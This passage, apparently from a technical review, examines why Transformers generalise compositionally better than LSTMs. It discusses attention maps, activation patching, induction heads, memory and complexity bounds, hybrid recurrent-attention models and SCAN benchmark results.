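| Next token | | | | b | d | c |

The feed-forward layer has one hidden unit for every pair of a function $F$ and a symbol $x$. Such a unit can compute

$$h_{F,x} = \max\big(0,\ [\text{symbol is } x] - [\text{task token is not } F]\big),$$

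where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. At position 4 only the unit for P and a is active. Its outgoing weights add b and subtract both a and P. Since the residual connection still carries a and P, they cancel, and only b remains for the final layer to predict. The new b then takes position 5, whose code matches that of Q, and the same weights perform the next step.

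The experiments use 21 functions and ten symbols, so this design needs 21 × 10 = 210 hidden units, but trained models needed about 500. Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that the extra units help optimisation.

The construction leaves out layer normalisation as well as the softmax. It shows that one layer is enough, but not whether training produces similar weights.

### Attention maps and probes

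Ramesh and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 50 in-order chains of five bijections. They then held one chain fixed and averaged the attention weights over 1,000 random inputs. At each step, the weight fell on the task token for the current function and the string it applied to. Unlike in the construction, attention has to fetch the symbol as well. The model writes each six-symbol string one symbol at a time, and the symbol it must transform next is always five places before the current position.

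The attention maps were identical for different choices of functions, so attention in this model depended on position and hardly at all on content. Its ability to compute weights from the content of tokens does not seem to matter here, and fixed connections from each output position to the right two inputs might work just as well. Freezing the averaged map and retraining the rest of the network could test this.

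Ramesh and colleagues took the model's own last layer, which turns vectors into token probabilities, and applied it to the output of every earlier attention and feed-forward layer. They call this a linear probe, though the term usually means a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors. The accuracy of these early predictions shows how close the answer is to its final form at each point. In a 12-layer model trained on 100 chains, accuracy rose sharply after feed-forward layers near the end and rarely after attention layers. In a one-layer model, it did not rise after attention but jumped after the feed-forward layer.

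The main text reports that accuracy jumps after the feed-forward layers. One caption in the appendix says instead that accuracy "increases sharply after an attention layer across all architectures", but the text beside the same figure agrees with the main text, so the caption is probably a mistake. Accuracy rose more gradually in deeper models. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that these models spread their functions over several layers, and that attention heads in each layer pass on the data when the prompt names a function stored in that layer.

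These findings fit the construction, but the trained models cannot match it completely. The construction's table does not depend on the task token's position, so it handles functions in any order. The trained 12-layer Transformer failed when a single function was out of its usual slot. If its attention also went by position, it would still have fetched the displaced task token, and the lookup would have failed. The position code also reaches the feed-forward layer, so the trained model's table may have entries for "P in slot 1" but none for "P in slot 3". The task tokens' vectors are consistent with this. After training on in-order chains only, functions from the same slot had related vectors, whereas in the construction all task tokens are unrelated.

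Transformers can represent a solution to ReCOGS, a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical forms, but training usually produces something else. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, wrote a program for the benchmark in RASP, a language that compiles to Transformer weights. The program needed a rule to skip nouns that follow a preposition. Without it, the program could take the girl as the one who slept in "the boy beside the girl slept". Bruns suspected that trained Transformers lack such a rule, and on that basis predicted 96 per cent of one category of their errors. In training, the Transformers had seen prepositional phrases modify only objects. On sentences in which such a phrase modifies the subject, they averaged 19.7 per cent, while the program scored 92.2.

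### Why the separation would make functions reusable

If attention delivers exactly the right two tokens, the feed-forward layer receives the same input for "P with a" in every chain. It has 210 cases to learn, and 50 random chains almost certainly include every function, so a new chain gives the layer no new inputs.

If the answer instead comes from a vector that depends on the whole chain, as an LSTM's state does unless training removes that dependence, each combination of chain, step and symbol is a separate case. With 3,125 chains, five steps and ten symbols, there are 156,250 cases, and fifty training chains cover 2,500 of them, or 1.6 per cent. To generalise, the LSTM has to learn, for example, that its answer at the second step should not depend on the functions in the other four slots. The training loss does not penalise this dependence as long as the network gets the 50 training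 chains right. This fits the LSTMs' improvement when each task token came directly before its output.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues, more generally, that a component of a network can handle a new combination only if the inputs it receives have already occurred in training. According to the paper, attention makes this more likely because it usually concentrates on a few inputs and the query at each position depends only on what that position holds. Attention also adds up the vectors it retrieves, so two inputs that differ only in order can give the component the same sum.

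The account predicts slightly more than the Transformers achieved. Among 25 random chains, each function has a $0.8^{25}$, or 0.4 per cent, chance of never appearing, so there is a better than 90 per cent chance that all 20 bijections appear. A model with a clean lookup table should have composed nearly everything, but the trained Transformer reached only 75 per cent. With so little variety, its answers seem to have still depended on parts of the chain that it should have ignored.

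### Interventions on attention heads

Attention maps and probes describe a model in normal operation. A head can put weight on a token without any later layer using the information retrieved from it. A probe is also a poor test for memorisation, because a model that had stored every training chain whole might still produce the answer in its last feed-forward layer. To establish that a component matters, an experimenter has to change what it does.

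Activation patching is the usual method, and Chen and colleagues used a form of it on Mamba. The experimenter stores a component's activations from one input and inserts them while the model runs on another input with a different answer. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that if accuracy on the second input falls, the component was necessary. Controls are important because any disturbance can lower accuracy. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls: inserting activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and patching randomly chosen heads outside the suspected circuit. The real patch has to have a larger effect than either control.

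In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) applied such methods to a Transformer trained on a compositional task. The model has two encoder layers and two decoder layers, with eight heads in each attention layer. Every problem defines its own vocabulary and functions. A prompt might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model must then output what "A S B" gives. The example shows that S outputs the colour of its third token, then the first, then the third, so the answer is "blue red blue". The model got 94 per cent of 2,000 new problems right.

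Tang and colleagues traced the answer backwards through the attention heads:

1. In the worked example, heads in the encoder link each colour on the right to its symbol on the left. The first "pink" thereby acquires the label "third".
2. Other encoder heads label colours by the place of their symbols in the question. Red becomes "first" and blue becomes "third".
3. A decoder head moves through the worked example and reads the label of the next colour, which is "third".
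4. The output head looks for a colour with the same label in the question, finds blue, and copies it to the output.

If this description is right, swapping the labels of A and B should make the model choose red where it would have chosen blue, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues swapped the two position codes at the start of this pathway and left the decoder's side of the match unchanged. The output head moved its attention to the other colour, as predicted. Randomly shuffling the position codes produced no such systematic shift. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map, because the researchers predicted a specific wrong answer and then produced it.

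The effect on the final output was smaller, with accuracy falling from 94 to 76 per cent, because other heads with similar roles still supplied the right colour. Removing any single head made little difference. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, an earlier version of the work, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) used two kinds of test because each can miss relevant heads. Keeping one head and replacing the others with their average activity shows whether that head is sufficient, but can miss heads that work only together. Replacing only that head shows whether it is necessary, but can miss a head that has a substitute.

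The circuit shares one weakness with the symbol-task models. When Tang and colleagues changed the question order from "A S B" to "S A B", accuracy fell to chance because the model relied on the function symbol being in second place. They also found a similar circuit in another model with more layers, longer functions and outputs of up to 16 tokens.

This experiment shows that attention plays a causal role in recombining known parts, but it does not confirm the whole select-then-compute mechanism. Ramesh and colleagues used fixed functions, which a network can store in its weights, whereas the functions Tang and colleagues used change with every prompt, so the model has to infer them from an example. Classifiers trained to identify the function from the network's internal vectors performed at chance, which suggests that the model had no separate representation of S to fetch. Instead, it moved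 colours according to their positions. Tang and colleagues distinguish this from "dictionary-like" functions such as addition, which models often implement in feed-forward layers.

They also analysed only attention heads, as did *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* in its patching experiments, which left every feed-forward layer unmodified. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) also searched only among heads, and found that those in the last layer were enough to preserve the full accuracy of a small arithmetic model. There is therefore more causal evidence that attention selects than that the feed-forward layer computes.

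### Induction heads

Ramesh and colleagues compare the copying step in their construction to an induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "x y" appeared earlier in a text, the head predicts y when x appears again. Because this rule works for any x and y, it applies to pairs that never occurred in training. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier research on small models identified these heads as critical for learning from examples in a prompt.

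The comparison with the symbol task is loose, however, because an induction head finds its target by matching content, whereas the head in the construction matches positions. The attention maps of the trained one-layer model show the same positional pattern. Tang and colleagues' circuit is closer to an induction head, since some of its encoder heads match a symbol in the examples with the same symbol in the question.

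*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) looked for a related mechanism in Gemma-2, a pretrained language model with 9 billion parameters. The task was off-by-one addition, in which every worked sum in the prompt has an answer that is one too high and the model must continue the pattern. This requires combining ordinary addition, which the model learned in training, with an extra step inferred from the examples. The researchers swapped activations between two versions of 100 prompts, each with four examples. The effects stood out in layers 35 and 38 at the answers to the worked sums, and in layers 32, 36 and 39 at the last equals sign. Information about the pattern therefore passes from the examples to the position where the model must answer. Only attention can move information between positions in this model, so the experiment shows more about where this happens than about whether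 a network without attention could do it.

### Attention guided by grammatical roles

Other researchers changed the architecture to separate the information that determines the attention weights from the information that attention retrieves. If this separation makes parts reusable, enforcing it should improve generalisation. They tested this on a version of SCAN whose training set contains "jump" only as a standalone command. The test commands combine "jump" with words such as "twice", which the models have seen only with other verbs, such as "walk".

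Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, built such a model from LSTMs with cross-attention. Each input word $x_j$ has a meaning vector $m_j = W_m x_j$, which contains no information about any other word. A separate LSTM reads the command in both directions, and its states determine the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The model chooses output $i$ from

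$$d_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, m_j$$

alone. The order of the words can therefore affect which word the model translates next, but not how it translates that word.

The best earlier recurrent model with attention had scored 12.5 per cent on this test. Russin and colleagues' model had a mean of 78.4 per cent and a median of 91.0 over 25 runs, though results varied widely between runs. When they let another LSTM process the meaning vectors, so that these also reflected neighbouring words, the mean fell to 42.3 per cent. Both versions had attention and recurrence, so the result supports the idea that separation helps and shows that an LSTM can benefit from it. The gain was limited to new combinations. On commands longer than those in training, the model scored 15.2 per cent, slightly below the earlier models.

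In *Systematicity Emerges in Transformers when Abstract Grammatical Roles Guide Attention*, Chakravarthy, Russin and O'Reilly (2022) applied the idea to Transformers. Their model has two streams, one that determines the queries and keys and one that determines the values. They could feed either words or grammatical labels into each stream, and one label covered all the basic verbs.

| Input for queries and keys | Input for values | Accuracy on new "jump" commands (%) |
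|---|---|---|
| Words | Words | 2.8 |
| Words | Labels | 0.22 |
| Labels | Words | 92.7 |

A standard Transformer scored 0.19 per cent. When labels guide attention, "jump twice" and "walk twice" produce the same queries and keys, so the attention pattern learned for one applies unchanged to the other. The model then needs only the value of "jump", which it learned from the command on its own. The labels were useless in the value stream because they remove the difference between jumping and walking.

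The researchers supplied the labels themselves, however, so the model did not have to learn that "jump" belongs with the other verbs, which is a large part of what it was supposed to learn. The 92.7 per cent accuracy also required two additions, a training loss on the labels and a threshold that removed small attention weights. With neither, mean accuracy was 16.2 per cent, and results varied widely between runs. When Chakravarthy and colleagues merged more words under the same labels, accuracy dropped because the model could no longer make distinctions that the commands require.

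The standard Transformer's low score is a problem for any simple version of the attention hypothesis. Its queries and keys come from the same vectors as its values, so attention can depend on which verb appears. This did no harm in the symbol task, because position alone identified the right tokens. On SCAN, the model has to learn which properties of a word should affect attention, and examples of "jump" on its own give it almost no evidence of this.

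*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) varied the attention pattern more directly. On eight tasks with formal structure, it compared standard attention with fixed sparse patterns, such as a window of nearby tokens, and with a version that kept only the highest-scoring tokens for each query. The fixed patterns brought no benefit. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens made training faster, and the models generalised at least as well as standard ones, so here the content of the tokens did matter. But the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the study does not show how the patterns would affect generalisation to new combinations.

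### Attention that also computes

In the account of Ramesh and colleagues, attention moves information and the feed-forward layer transforms it. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, argue that attention itself can choose among operations. A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the set of weights for another network. Multi-head attention has this form once its terms are regrouped. If $a_{hqk}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $k$ for the query at position $q$, the layer's output at $q$ is

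$$\sum_{k} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{hqk}\, W_h^{\text{out}} W_h^{\text{value}} \right) x_k.$$

Each head has its own matrix $W_h^{\text{out}} W_h^{\text{value}}$, and the attention weights mix these matrices into one that acts on $x_k$. With two heads, weights of 0.8 and 0 apply only the first head's operation, scaled by 0.8, while weights of 0.4 and 0.4 apply an equal blend of both. Schug and colleagues call the list of $H$ weights, one per head, a latent code. Every pair of positions uses the same matrices, which should encourage a network to reuse operations in new combinations.

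Schug and colleagues tested the idea with a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of patterns. Each panel consists of four numbers, and each number follows one of eight rules along a row. They kept a quarter of the rule combinations out of training. With enough data and large enough models, Transformers solved about 80 per cent of problems with unseen combinations. A simple classifier trained on the latent codes from familiar combinations could also identify the rules in unseen ones, especially when the codes came from later layers. The codes for addition and subtraction were very similar.

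A classifier might predict the rule from the code even if the network does not use it, so Schug and colleagues also altered the mechanism. When they used a single head, which can only rescale one matrix rather than mix several, accuracy on unseen combinations dropped noticeably. They then strengthened the mechanism by adding a nonlinear step inside attention and normalising the weights across heads. This version did better with small models and limited data. On a second task, with logical functions, it also lost less accuracy as they held out more combinations, though this improvement required both changes. None of the models could handle combinations of logical terms that were themselves new.

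*Compositional Attention* (2021) describes a related limit: a standard head always extracts the same features from whatever token it finds, so a network that needs to pair the same search with a different extraction may have to relearn that search in another head. Making the pairing flexible improved results on a variety of tasks, including some with test data that differed from the training data.

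Results on the symbol task show no sign of such a mechanism. Ramesh and colleagues varied the number of heads in their one-layer Transformer and found no change in accuracy, whereas performance on the matrices task dropped with only one head. This may be because the symbol task names its functions explicitly, so a single lookup after attention is enough, while the matrices task requires the model to infer several rules at once.

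## Mathematical results on what recurrent state and attention can compute

The simplest explanation for why the LSTMs fail on the symbol task would be that they have too little memory, since an LSTM has to fit everything it will need later into a state of fixed size. The task is small enough to check this by counting bits.

### How much an LSTM has to remember

Once it has read the prompt, the LSTM of Ramesh and colleagues must know which of five functions stands in each of five slots, and which of ten symbols stands in each of six places. That comes to

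$$5\log_2 5 + 6\log_2 10 \approx 11.6 + 19.9 = 31.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The memory load hardly grows after that. Each symbol the model writes depends on the one six places earlier, so it can replace the old symbol in memory with the new one. It must also track its position in the 41-token sequence, which takes another 5.4 bits, bringing the total to about 37.

The cell of an LSTM layer of width 256 contains 256 numbers, which can hold 8,192 bits at 32 bits each. Even if each number could reliably record only its sign, the cell would hold 256 bits, seven times what the task requires.

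The training scores also suggest that the LSTM did not fail for lack of capacity. A two-layer LSTM of this width scored 99.3 per cent on the training compositions. Because the strings were random, its state must have retained almost all of each string, as well as which of the 50 training chains to apply. Distinguishing 50 chains takes only 5.6 bits, compared with 11.6 for all 3,125. A state that identifies a chain only as, say, number 17 of 50 is enough for a perfect training score but useless for a new chain. The state could easily have held the other six bits, and even the widest LSTMs failed on new chains.

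A network must also be able to use what it stores. Here the one-layer construction behind Theorem C.1 is informative, because its attention has no softmax and a recurrent network can therefore carry it out. If $p_s$ is the code of position $s$ and $Vz_s$ is the task token there, the attention sum can be rearranged as

$$\sum_{s \le t} (p_s \cdot p_t)\, V z_s = S_t\, p_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + (V z_t)\, p_t^{\top}.$$

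The matrix $S_t$ is a recurrent state of fixed size. It stores each function under the code of its slot, and multiplying $S_t$ by the current position's code retrieves the right function. For 21 functions and three slots, it needs 63 numbers. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) counts such linear Transformers as recurrent models because their state has a fixed size. An LSTM has no such matrix, but its gates could in principle do the same by keeping each function in its own part of the cell.

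Lack of capacity therefore does not explain why the LSTMs failed on new chains. The explanation must lie in what training finds.

### Copying and lookup in long inputs

Memory does become the limit when inputs grow. Suppose a recurrent model reads a string of letters and then has to write it out again. Once it has finished reading, everything it writes depends on its state alone. If two strings leave it in the same state, it writes the same thing for both and gets at least one of them wrong. It can therefore copy at most as many strings as it has states. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, use this argument to bound the error on random strings of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ letters:

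$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of possible states. A model with 10 bits of state has 1,024 of them. There are 17,576 strings of three letters, so it can copy at most 6 per cent of those correctly. The bound puts no limit on the number of weights or on how long each update takes, so it applies to LSTMs, to Mamba and to any other model with a fixed state.

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer Transformer that copies very long strings. At each step it takes the last $n$ letters it has written, finds the same $n$ letters in the original, and copies the letter that follows. Suppose the original is "t k b r k p" and the model has written "t k". With $n = 2$ it finds "t k" in one place and copies b. With $n = 1$ it would find "k" in two places, one followed by b and the other by p. This method extends the induction head and can fail only when a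 run of $n$ letters repeats. In a random string the probability of a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, which is 0.8 per cent for 300 letters and $n = 5$. The model's width grows in proportion to $n \log D$, while the longest string it can handle grows as $D^n$.

The counting argument also applies to the Transformer, which meets the memory requirement because its store of keys and values grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues point out that this store is nearly the smallest that any copying method could use.

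Their experiments show that a theorem about capacity falls well short of predicting what a trained model will do. A string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits. An LSTM with 40 million weights has far more room than that, yet it never learned to copy such strings, even when scored letter by letter, which is more lenient, though it did learn to copy shorter ones. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they had 160 million weights and the researchers could not get a larger LSTM to train.

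Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, and every model eventually mastered those lengths. On longer strings, the LSTM's and Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the Transformers' accuracy declined gradually. The trained Transformers also failed on strings that contained long repeats, as one would expect if they copied by matching runs of letters. Among pretrained language models, the Pythia Transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at finding a number in a phone book given in the prompt, although Mamba predicts ordinary text slightly better.

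Looking up a single item runs into the same limit. In the index lookup task of Bhattamishra and colleagues, a model reads $N$ symbols followed by a number $i$, and must output the $i$-th symbol. Their proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice runs the recurrent network on the symbols and sends Bob its state, and Bob feeds in the number and reads off the answer. Alice does not know which number Bob has, so her message must contain every symbol. A network with $m$ units of $b$ bits each therefore needs

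$$m \ge N/b.$$

A Transformer can do the task with one layer. Each position has its own vector, and the number $i$ has the same vector as position $i$, so the query for $i$ matches the right key. If these vectors all had to be at right angles, the width would have to grow as fast as $N$. But a space of about $\log N$ dimensions has room for $N$ vectors that are nearly at right angles, and attention can exaggerate the small differences between them. In the construction, a vector's product with itself is at least 3/4, and its product with any other is at most 1/4. After multiplying these products by a factor $\eta$, the softmax gives the right position a weight of at least

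$$\frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\eta/2}}.$$

To reach a weight of 3/4, $\eta$ must be $2\ln(3N)$, which is 16 for a thousand symbols and 30 for a million.

These results formalise the idea that attention is good at lookup. They don't account for the symbol task, because for its sequences of $N = 41$ tokens and 32-bit numbers, the lookup bound requires a width of only two.

### What one layer of attention cannot do

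Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that recurrent networks have the advantage in deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced, when the nesting never exceeds a fixed depth. A recurrent network needs to store only the brackets that are still open, so its size does not depend on the length of the string. The table shows how the size of each model must grow with the length of the input, with a dash where Bhattamishra and colleagues give no result.

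| Task | Recurrent model | One-layer Transformer | Two-layer Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index lookup | Linear | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| Balanced brackets of bounded depth | Constant | Linear | – |
| Equality of two strings | Linear | Linear | Logarithmic |
| Nearest neighbour among labelled examples | Linear | – | Logarithmic |

The limit on one-layer Transformers comes from another argument about Alice and Bob. Attention outputs one sum divided by another, and each position adds its own term to both sums. Alice and Bob can therefore divide the positions between them in any way, compute their own parts of the sums, and exchange the totals. These totals have a fixed number of entries, however many positions each person holds. If some way of dividing the input would force them to exchange more information than these totals can hold, the layer is too small for the task.

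The same property of attention limits how well a single layer can compose two functions when the prompt defines them. Suppose the prompt lists the values of $g$ and then of $f$ for $n$ items, followed by an item $x$, and the model must output $g(f(x))$. The final position computes its query from $x$, before it has any information about $f(x)$. The entries for $g$ thus contribute to the sums without any indication of which one matters. Changing $f$ can make any entry of $g$ the relevant one, so the contribution from $g$ has to preserve its whole table. There are $n^n$ possible tables, and with $H$ heads of dimension $d$ and $b$-bit numbers this gives

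$$H(d+1)\,b \ \ge\ n \log_2 n.$$

A second layer makes it possible to compute $g(f(x))$. The first layer copies $f(x)$ to the final position, and the second uses it to look up the right entry of $g$.

Ramesh and colleagues used a Transformer with 12 heads of dimension 10, for which the left side is 4,224 bits at 32-bit precision. The bound takes effect only for tables of about 475 items or more, and their tables had ten. Their functions were also fixed rather than defined in the prompt, so the bound does not explain why their Transformer failed to compose two bijections in the direct format.

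### State tracking and fixed depth

Adding layers does not remove every limit. For example, each token in a sequence might be an instruction to rearrange five cups in a row. There are 120 possible arrangements, so a recurrent network can keep track with seven bits and one update per token. A Transformer has to work out the result of all the moves within its fixed number of layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Each new state depends on the previous one, and information in a Transformer can only move upwards through the layers. If the model updates the state token by token, each state must be in a higher layer than the last, and the model eventually runs out of layers.

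Some tasks allow a shortcut. If every token adds a number and the model needs only the last digit of the total, it can add all the numbers at once because their order doesn't matter. With the cups, order does matter, and whether a comparable shortcut exists depends on whether the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which is an open question. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that accept any number of inputs. NC¹ contains those solvable by circuits of polynomial size whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

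Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) with showing that a TC⁰ circuit family can compute one forward pass of a Transformer with fixed depth and numbers of $O(\log n)$ bits. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that a TC⁰ solution to it would yield one for every other problem in the class. If the two classes differ, no such fixed-depth Transformer can track the cups at every length in one forward pass.

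Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, but the limit was still conditional in November 2026, when *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) stated that it holds "unless" the classes are equal. That month Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, differ. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

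Under stricter assumptions about precision, the limit no longer depends on an open question. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists a result by London and Kanade that places Transformers in AC⁰ if they use a constant number of bits and round after every arithmetic operation. AC⁰ is TC⁰ without majority gates, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether a string has an odd number of ones. Tracking cups includes this problem, since a one can stand for swapping the first two cups and a zero for leaving them alone. Real networks have fixed precision, but they don't necessarily round this way, and both bounds concern inputs of unlimited length.

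For any given input length, a modest number of layers can be enough. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that about $\log n$ layers are necessary and sufficient for recognising regular languages, which include tasks like the cups, on inputs of length $n$. The network can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that a thousand moves take ten rounds. They note that the proof shows only that such solutions exist, not whether a network can learn them.

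The symbol task is closely related, because a chain of bijections is a series of rearrangements of ten symbols. A direct-format model would therefore face the same limit if chains could be arbitrarily long. With chains of five functions, a 12-layer model has more layers than it needs. The step-by-step format avoids the problem at any length because it gives the Transformer a kind of recurrence through the tokens it writes.

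### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

If recurrence is suited to updating a state and attention to fetching information, a network with both should handle tasks that require the two together. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* for what they call function-composition tasks. In these tasks, the model must compute $F(u, v)$, where $u$ is a passage of $m$ tokens and $v$ is a small control value that may depend on the whole input. The term does not refer here to chaining known functions.

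In a simplified case, the input is a sequence of letters and numbers, and the most recent number sets how far back the model must look. In "7 a c 3 d f g b", the last number is 3, so the answer is the third letter from the end, f. For tasks in which any part of $u$ could be needed, depending on $v$, Cooper and colleagues prove that a purely recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to $m$. Stacking layers does not avoid this, because a single recurrent layer can imitate the whole stack if its state holds as many bits as the states of all the stacked layers combined.

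Their bound for Transformers applies to sliding-window attention, in which each layer can access only a limited number of recent tokens. If the answer can depend on a token at least $R$ places back, the window sizes of all the layers must add up to at least $R$. Ordinary attention satisfies this condition, but only by keeping the whole input in memory.

In the hybrid construction, the recurrent layer carries the latest number forward, which takes very few bits, and attention uses that number as a query over the recent letters. This resembles the model of Russin and colleagues, in which an LSTM determined where attention was directed. The hybrid's size grows only with the logarithm of the task's size, and its working memory grows more slowly than the input. On two of the tasks, trained hybrids matched or exceeded pure models with six times as many parameters. On sequences longer than those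 in training, their accuracy was about 10 per cent higher than that of pure Transformers.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, go further and prove that some formal problems related to running code are beyond both Transformers and their chosen recurrent layer, but within reach of a combination. The recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, stores values in a matrix under keys, as in the rearranged attention sum above, but it can also revise what it has stored:

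$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

Here $k_t$ is a key of length 1, $v_t$ is the new value, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1. With $\beta_t = 1/2$, the layer erases the old value under $k_t$ before it writes the new one. As $\beta_t$ approaches 1, it reverses the sign of the old value instead. If $k_t$ points along the difference between the keys of two cups, this reversal swaps their contents, so the layer can follow a sequence of swaps. Without the factor of 2, the layer could only shrink the component along $k_t$, so it could not swap anything in one step. Merrill and colleagues note that Mamba and linear attention lack this ability, so not every recurrent model can track state.

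They then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a Transformer of nearly the same size. In the hybrid, Gated DeltaNet layers replaced three of every four attention layers. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. On RULER, a test of long inputs, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, while Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of that difference came from a newer method of extending the context, since the hybrid scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method.

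This is good evidence that a language model can benefit from having recurrence as well as attention, but weaker evidence that the specific theorem explains the benefit. After initial pretraining, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code (17.1 against 19.6), although the theory suggests it should have an advantage there. Further training on selected data put the hybrid slightly ahead. None of these benchmarks holds back combinations of known parts for testing, so they don't measure compositional generalisation as the symbol task does.

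### The missing theorems about learning

The separations and constructions above address whether there are weights that compute a given function. A guarantee for the symbol task would have to show that gradient descent learns the compositional rule rather than memorising the 50 training chains.

Learners with more built-in structure can have guarantees of this kind. *The Lagrangian Brain* describes a method that records every triple of state, symbol and next state in its training sequences and forbids all others. According to its theorems, a law learned this way from small examples is exact at every size. A learner for the symbol task could likewise record triples of function, symbol and result. After seeing all 210 of them, it would answer correctly on all four million chains. It would succeed because its design limits each step to the current function and symbol, so it cannot learn a table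 of whole chains.

A Transformer comes close to this learner if its attention always delivers only the right function and symbol, but the architecture doesn't ensure this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* links success on new combinations to the inputs that a network's components receive, but a full guarantee would also require proof that training produces suitable components. There appears to be no such proof for ordinary Transformers trained on a small set of chains, and no proof that LSTMs trained on the same chains must fail.

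The Transformer may learn the compositional solution because it takes fewer units. The feed-forward layer needs 210 entries for this solution, against up to 2,500 for memorising the 50 training chains step by step. If gradient descent tends towards solutions that use fewer units, it would favour the rule that generalises. An LSTM could use the same 210 entries, but learning to store and retrieve the functions separately might take more units than memorising 50 chains. Measuring how large a network of each type must be to learn each solution would test this explanation.

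## Benchmark comparisons in which both architectures have attention

The LSTMs that failed on the symbol task had no attention. Four older benchmarks, SCAN, PCFG SET, COGS and CFQ, require a model to translate an input into an output. The LSTMs that researchers compared with Transformers on these benchmarks had cross-attention, which gave them direct access to the input. If that access were all that LSTMs without attention lacked, these LSTMs should have done about as well as the Transformers.

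These results date from 2017 to 2020, when researchers mostly trained small models from scratch on each benchmark. Later methods raised many of the scores. Unlike the step-by-step symbol task, these benchmarks have outputs with no intermediate results, so they are closer to the direct format, in which Ramesh and colleagues' Transformer could not compose even two bijections.

### Recurrent networks on SCAN

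SCAN consists of 20,910 commands, each paired with the actions it calls for. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk". Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the benchmark in *Generalization without Systematicity* and tested 180 recurrent architectures on it. They used LSTMs, GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler gated cell) and simple recurrent networks, which have no gates. They tested each type with and without cross-attention, at two depths, five widths and three levels of dropout (randomly disabling units during training).

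The best architecture overall was a two-layer LSTM without attention. The table compares its accuracy on four tests with that of the best architecture for each test. An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence of actions is right.

| Test | Best architecture overall (%) | Best architecture for this test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the commands | 99.7 | 99.8 (LSTM, no attention) |
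| Longer outputs | 13.8 | 20.8 (GRU with attention) |
| New commands with "turn left" | 90.0 | 90.3 (GRU with attention) |
| New commands with "jump" | 0.08 | 1.2 (LSTM with attention) |

In the random test, the commands were new but closely resembled those in training. In the length test, the networks trained on outputs of up to 22 actions and were tested on outputs of 24 to 48. In the "jump" test, which Russin and colleagues later used, "jump" appeared in training only as a command on its own.

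The "turn left" test is built the same way, yet many networks passed it. Lake and Baroni explain that the action of turning left also occurs in the outputs of other training commands, such as "walk left", so a network can learn how it fits into longer sequences, whereas the action of jumping occurs in only one training example. They found evidence of this in the best LSTM's vectors for whole commands. The vector for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with that for "look", on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but no vector had a similarity above 0.15 with that for "jump". The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

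Attention made the largest difference to the simple recurrent networks. On the random test, the best one without attention scored under 1.5 per cent, while those with attention averaged 59.7 per cent and ranged from 18.4 to 94.0. The networks without attention did just as badly on their own training commands, so attention helped simple recurrent networks learn the task itself. The LSTMs and GRUs learned it without attention, probably because no SCAN command has more than nine words.

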